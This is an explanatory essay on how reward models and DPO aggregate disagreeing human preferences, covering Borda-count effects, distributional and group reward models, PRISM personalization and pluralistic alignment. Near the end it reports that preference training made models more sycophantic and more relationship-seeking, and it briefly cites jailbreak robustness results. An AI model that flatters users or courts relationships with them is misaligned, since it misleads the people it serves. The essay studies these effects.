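The probability that a rater picks A depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives A a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. As with soft labels, the best fit gives each option a probability equal to the share of raters who picked it. If 60 percent of raters pick A, e^gap must equal 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

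Two very different populations lead to this gap. In one, everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A 60 percent of the time. In the other, 60 percent of people always pick A and 40 percent always pick B. The reward model is the same for both populations, as a soft label would be.

The next stage of training can make the minority's answer almost disappear. The developer trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for departing from its original behavior. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original assistant gives A and B equally often. With β = 1, the trained assistant gives A 60 percent of the time, like the raters. With β = 0.1, the ratio of A to B becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives A 98 percent of the time.

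A β of 0.1 is a common default in direct preference optimization (DPO), according to *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026). DPO trains the assistant on the choices without a separate reward model but has the same best solution.

### Pooled choices as an election

A reward model usually receives only the prompt and the answers, not the rater's identity, income or reasons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They proved that when hidden context affects raters' choices, preference learning that pools those choices ranks answers by Borda count.

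Borda count is a voting rule. With three candidates, each ballot gives two points to the voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the last. Ranking candidates by total points gives the same order as ranking them by their average share of the vote in one-on-one contests against each of the others.

A reward model does the same because, at the best fit, the predicted number of comparisons each answer wins equals the number it actually won. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by wins. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

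Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40 percent prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with both B and C. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C, it would score A highest. Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 percent and A wins.

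Borda count can also rank options differently than total benefit would. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an AI assistant for college applicants who mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The table adds invented numbers to this example and assumes that 80 percent of users come from high-income families and that a point of benefit means the same for everyone.

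| Answer | Benefit to each high-income user | Benefit to each low-income user | Average benefit | Average share of comparisons won | Benefit to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the grant | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 80% | 0 |
| Mentions it in one line | 9 | 30 | 13.2 | 50% | 9 |
| Explains how to apply | 8 | 40 | 14.4 | 20% | 8 |

Ranking by comparisons won reverses the order given by average benefit. The choices show that high-income students prefer not to read about the grant, but not that this preference is worth only a point or two. Rankings of smells had the same limitation.

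Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. But they proved that pooled learning gives the right order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition is close to assuming one true value plus random error. The condition fails in the grant example because the students differ much more about the grant than about the answer that leaves it out.

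Ignoring how strongly people feel also has an advantage, because a rule that counts intensity could give too much power to the people with the most extreme preferences.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

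P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some raters love and others hate should get a large σ. A single 60–40 split isn't enough to estimate this, since a small gap in means and a large σ can produce the same split. Comparisons with other answers help. If A still loses 40 percent of the time to answers that nearly everyone considers poor, its σ must be large.

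They tested the method on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. The answers explained 89 percent of the variation in predicted scores when the model trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent when it trained on the harmlessness data alone, and 53 percent when it trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data showed that the method had detected a conflict between the two goals, even though the data had no labels showing which goal each choice reflected.

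A developer can use the distribution cautiously by ranking answers on a low percentile instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25 percent of cases. A second version of their method, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, did so in 32 percent of cases using the mean and 13 percent using the first percentile. Its accuracy in rating helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from using the low percentile rather than from predicting a distribution. Using a low percentile could also suppress a frank answer on a contested subject because a few people strongly dislike it.

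Like a soft label, the predicted distribution doesn't show who disagrees, and raters who waver also make it wider.

### Separate scores for groups and individuals

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) train a separate reward model for each group of raters, without knowing the groups in advance. Their method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps. Dawid and Skene's method alternates in a similar way, but it estimates a single set of true labels. Chakraborty and colleagues then train the assistant to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. In the grant example, this rule picks the one-line mention.

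Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70 percent accuracy. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy fell to 49 percent, and at ten to one it fell to 42 percent, worse than guessing.

The grouping method sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. An assistant trained for the worst-off group beat the original assistant in 58 percent of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60 percent by the second's. An assistant trained on a single reward model with a ten-to-one majority won 55 and 45 percent. GPT-4 also judged these comparisons. Simulated users following the same instructions are probably much more alike than real members of a group, so real groups would be harder to find.

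The method also requires knowing which choices came from the same person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that grouping is hopeless if the data don't identify users and each user may have made only one choice.

It is also hard to tell which group is worst off, because adding five points to all of one group's scores can change which group has the lowest score without changing any predicted choices. This is the failure of scalar invariance described earlier for odor ratings. A developer could set each group's score for the original assistant to zero, but this treats the groups as equally well off at the start.

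A personal reward model scores answers for one individual. PRISM is the main public dataset for testing personalization. To build it, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

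Sliders record how strongly someone prefers an answer, though people use them differently. Everyone in PRISM spoke English, and the sample overrepresents White, Western and educated people. Participants mostly agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers matter, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They agreed much less about whether AI should be aligned with their values, where the average rating was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

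Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited participants back to try models trained on their earlier ratings. In the personal model, each user has a vector, made by mixing a shared set of vectors, that comes before the user's message in the input. The model is trained with DPO instead of a reward model. In part of the training, the user's vector is replaced with a generic one, which is also used for new users. This resembles the winning method in the odor contest, which mixed each person's ratings with the panel's average.

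The 530 people who returned talked with four models without knowing which was which:

- the original model;
- one trained on everyone's pooled preferences;
- one trained with personal vectors;
- one that received a written description of the user.

People preferred both of the newly trained models to the other two, but the personal one was only marginally better than the pooled one. As in the odor contest, modeling individuals added little to modeling the average. One reason may be that PRISM has only about 46 ratings per person. Tastes may also have changed in two years. The pooled model can also pick up some personal preferences indirectly, because people with different tastes may ask different questions.

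Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each returning participant. The simulations ranked the four models in roughly the right order, but predicted individual judgments much less accurately than the participants' own consistency would allow. This is another reason to be cautious about results from simulated groups.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three goals for an assistant whose users disagree:

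- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if a significant share of people would agree with it.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of thought.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 percent of people would say yes, it says yes 60 percent of the time.

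Each goal and training method resembles a technique for odor labels.

| For AI answers | For odor labels | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for pooled choices | Aggregated label | How strongly people feel, and who disagrees |
| Predicted distribution of scores | Predicted mean and standard deviation | Who disagrees |
| One reward model per group | Merging labels within groups | Disagreement within a group |
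| Personal reward model | Rater vector | Little, if there are enough labels per person |
| Overton pluralism | List of every descriptor that many people chose | How many people hold each view |
| Steerable pluralism | Model of a chosen rater, group or jury | Disagreement within the chosen group |
| Distributional pluralism | Soft label | Who disagrees |

Overton pluralism suits requests for advice, but it can give a fringe view the same space as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest also reporting how much support each answer has. Steerable pluralism suits personalization, but broad categories such as nationality can produce stereotypes. Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys, but it requires a target population, and the choice isn't obvious for an assistant used worldwide.

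Progress on the three goals has been uneven. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personal reward models as a method for steerable pluralism, and several such models already exist. For Overton pluralism, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, while an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarize their outputs. But *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that few papers try to make a model match a population's distribution of values. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that standard training moves models away from such distributions. The earlier calculation, in which a 60–40 split became 98–2, shows one way this can happen.

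### Changing the raters or the merging rule

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how different ways of handling disagreement among raters affect a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers to prompts related to gender, with about three raters per answer. They merged the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven language models on them. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the results.

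| Ratings used for training | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average of each answer's ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative, because keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. But averaging, which also merges the ratings, did about as well as keeping them separate. The difference may come from how much information each rule discards. For example, if three raters answer 1, 1 and 5, the majority label is 1, while the average rounds to 2. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 percent of answers, so the set with unanimous ratings probably contained only about 260 of the 1,761 answers. The test also assumes that less toxicity is always better, so it doesn't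 measure whether a model represents minority views.

The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on White raters' feedback scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black raters'. But GPT-4o-mini assigned those scores, and Black users may judge emotional awareness differently, so this doesn't show which model they would prefer. Agreement within each group was low (0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so much of the disagreement was between people of the same gender, race or politics.

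Forcing people to choose one answer can hide that they would accept several. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three answers and was judged by three of the participants, who could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79 percent of prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted.

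The 79 percent is about what chance would produce. Raters accepted 65 percent of the answers overall. If they had accepted answers at random at this rate, at least two of three raters would have accepted a given answer 72 percent of the time, and about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more such answers. The figure therefore doesn't support Chua and colleagues' suggestion that the extra answers reflect distinct cultural views.

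The raters' written justifications are better evidence. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a pragmatic answer. Two of them also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business practice, and gave coherent reasons. In 70 percent of cases, the same rater accepted more than one answer, so a 60–40 split in forced choices may sometimes come from people who would be content with either answer.

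*MixDPO* tries to account for how strongly people feel. Ordinary DPO assumes all raters are equally sensitive to a difference in quality. Imai and colleagues let this sensitivity vary and estimate its distribution from the raters' choices. On PRISM data, their two versions raised one small model's win rate against a common baseline from 51 percent to 60 and 62 percent, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Gains of about 3 points for a second model weren't statistically significant. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, one version gained about 2 points, while the version that did best on PRISM lost 11 points with one model and 17 with the other.

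The sensitivity is always positive, so the method can represent people who care more or less about the same idea of quality, but not people who want opposite things. If 40 percent of raters firmly prefer B, the method can only treat this as weak support for A. This may be why it found little variety in Anthropic's dataset, where Siththaranjan and colleagues had found a clear conflict between the two goals.

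In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) steer a model toward a group's values with few or no human labels. A language model guesses how the group would answer survey questions, then revises the guesses until each is as predictable as possible from the others. The revised guesses serve as examples in the prompt for new questions. With these examples, the model predicted countries' answers with 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 71.2 percent using real survey answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 percent. With examples that were equally accurate but less coherent, the model scored about 8 points lower.

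The guesses worked poorly for some countries. For Nigeria, adding four human answers to the questions the model was least certain about raised accuracy by 33 points, to 70 percent. Four answers to random questions raised it only to 42 percent. But Mahbub and colleagues tried this on only three countries, with a single random seed.

The accuracy score counts only each group's most common answer as correct. If 45 percent of Nigerians choose that answer, a model that gives it is scored as fully correct, even though the other 55 percent chose differently. A coherent set of answers may also be more uniform than any real person's views.

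### Objections

**Personalization may lead models to flatter users and may divide people.** In the PRISM-X experiment, training on people's preferences made models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded both traits in short conversations, though the traits may be harmful over time. Training on pooled preferences had these effects too, so avoiding personalization wouldn't prevent flattery. Developers could personalize tone and length while giving everyone the same facts, and present several views on contested questions even when they know the user's opinion. The conversations were too short to show whether personalization pushes people apart. Participants viewed systems that ask about their preferences more favorably than systems that infer them from demographics or chat history.

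**Some acts need one rule for everyone.** If 5 percent of people would approve of giving out a stranger's address, a distributionally pluralistic assistant would do so one time in 20. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such randomness is wrong when a model's behavior needs tight control, and they allow limits on which answers count as reasonable, with pluralism applying within those limits. Disagreement still matters when a developer chooses the limits, since the developer may want to avoid a rule that one group strongly rejects. Asking which rules people can accept, as Chua and colleagues did for answers, might identify a rule that few people reject, even if it is hardly anyone's favorite.

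**Someone must still choose how to combine preferences.** In the grant example, Borda count selects the answer that doesn't mention the grant, maximizing average benefit selects the full explanation, and protecting the worse-off group selects the one-line mention. Data about the students can't determine which rule is fair. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a problem of governance, in which institutions must keep deciding whose interests count and what to give up for them, and affected people must be able to contest those decisions.

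This objection applies equally to ordinary pooled training, which uses Borda count whether or not the developer intended it. Developers could calculate the result under several rules and publish the cases where the results differ. In those cases, such as the grant example, they have to justify their choice of rule to the people who lose by it.
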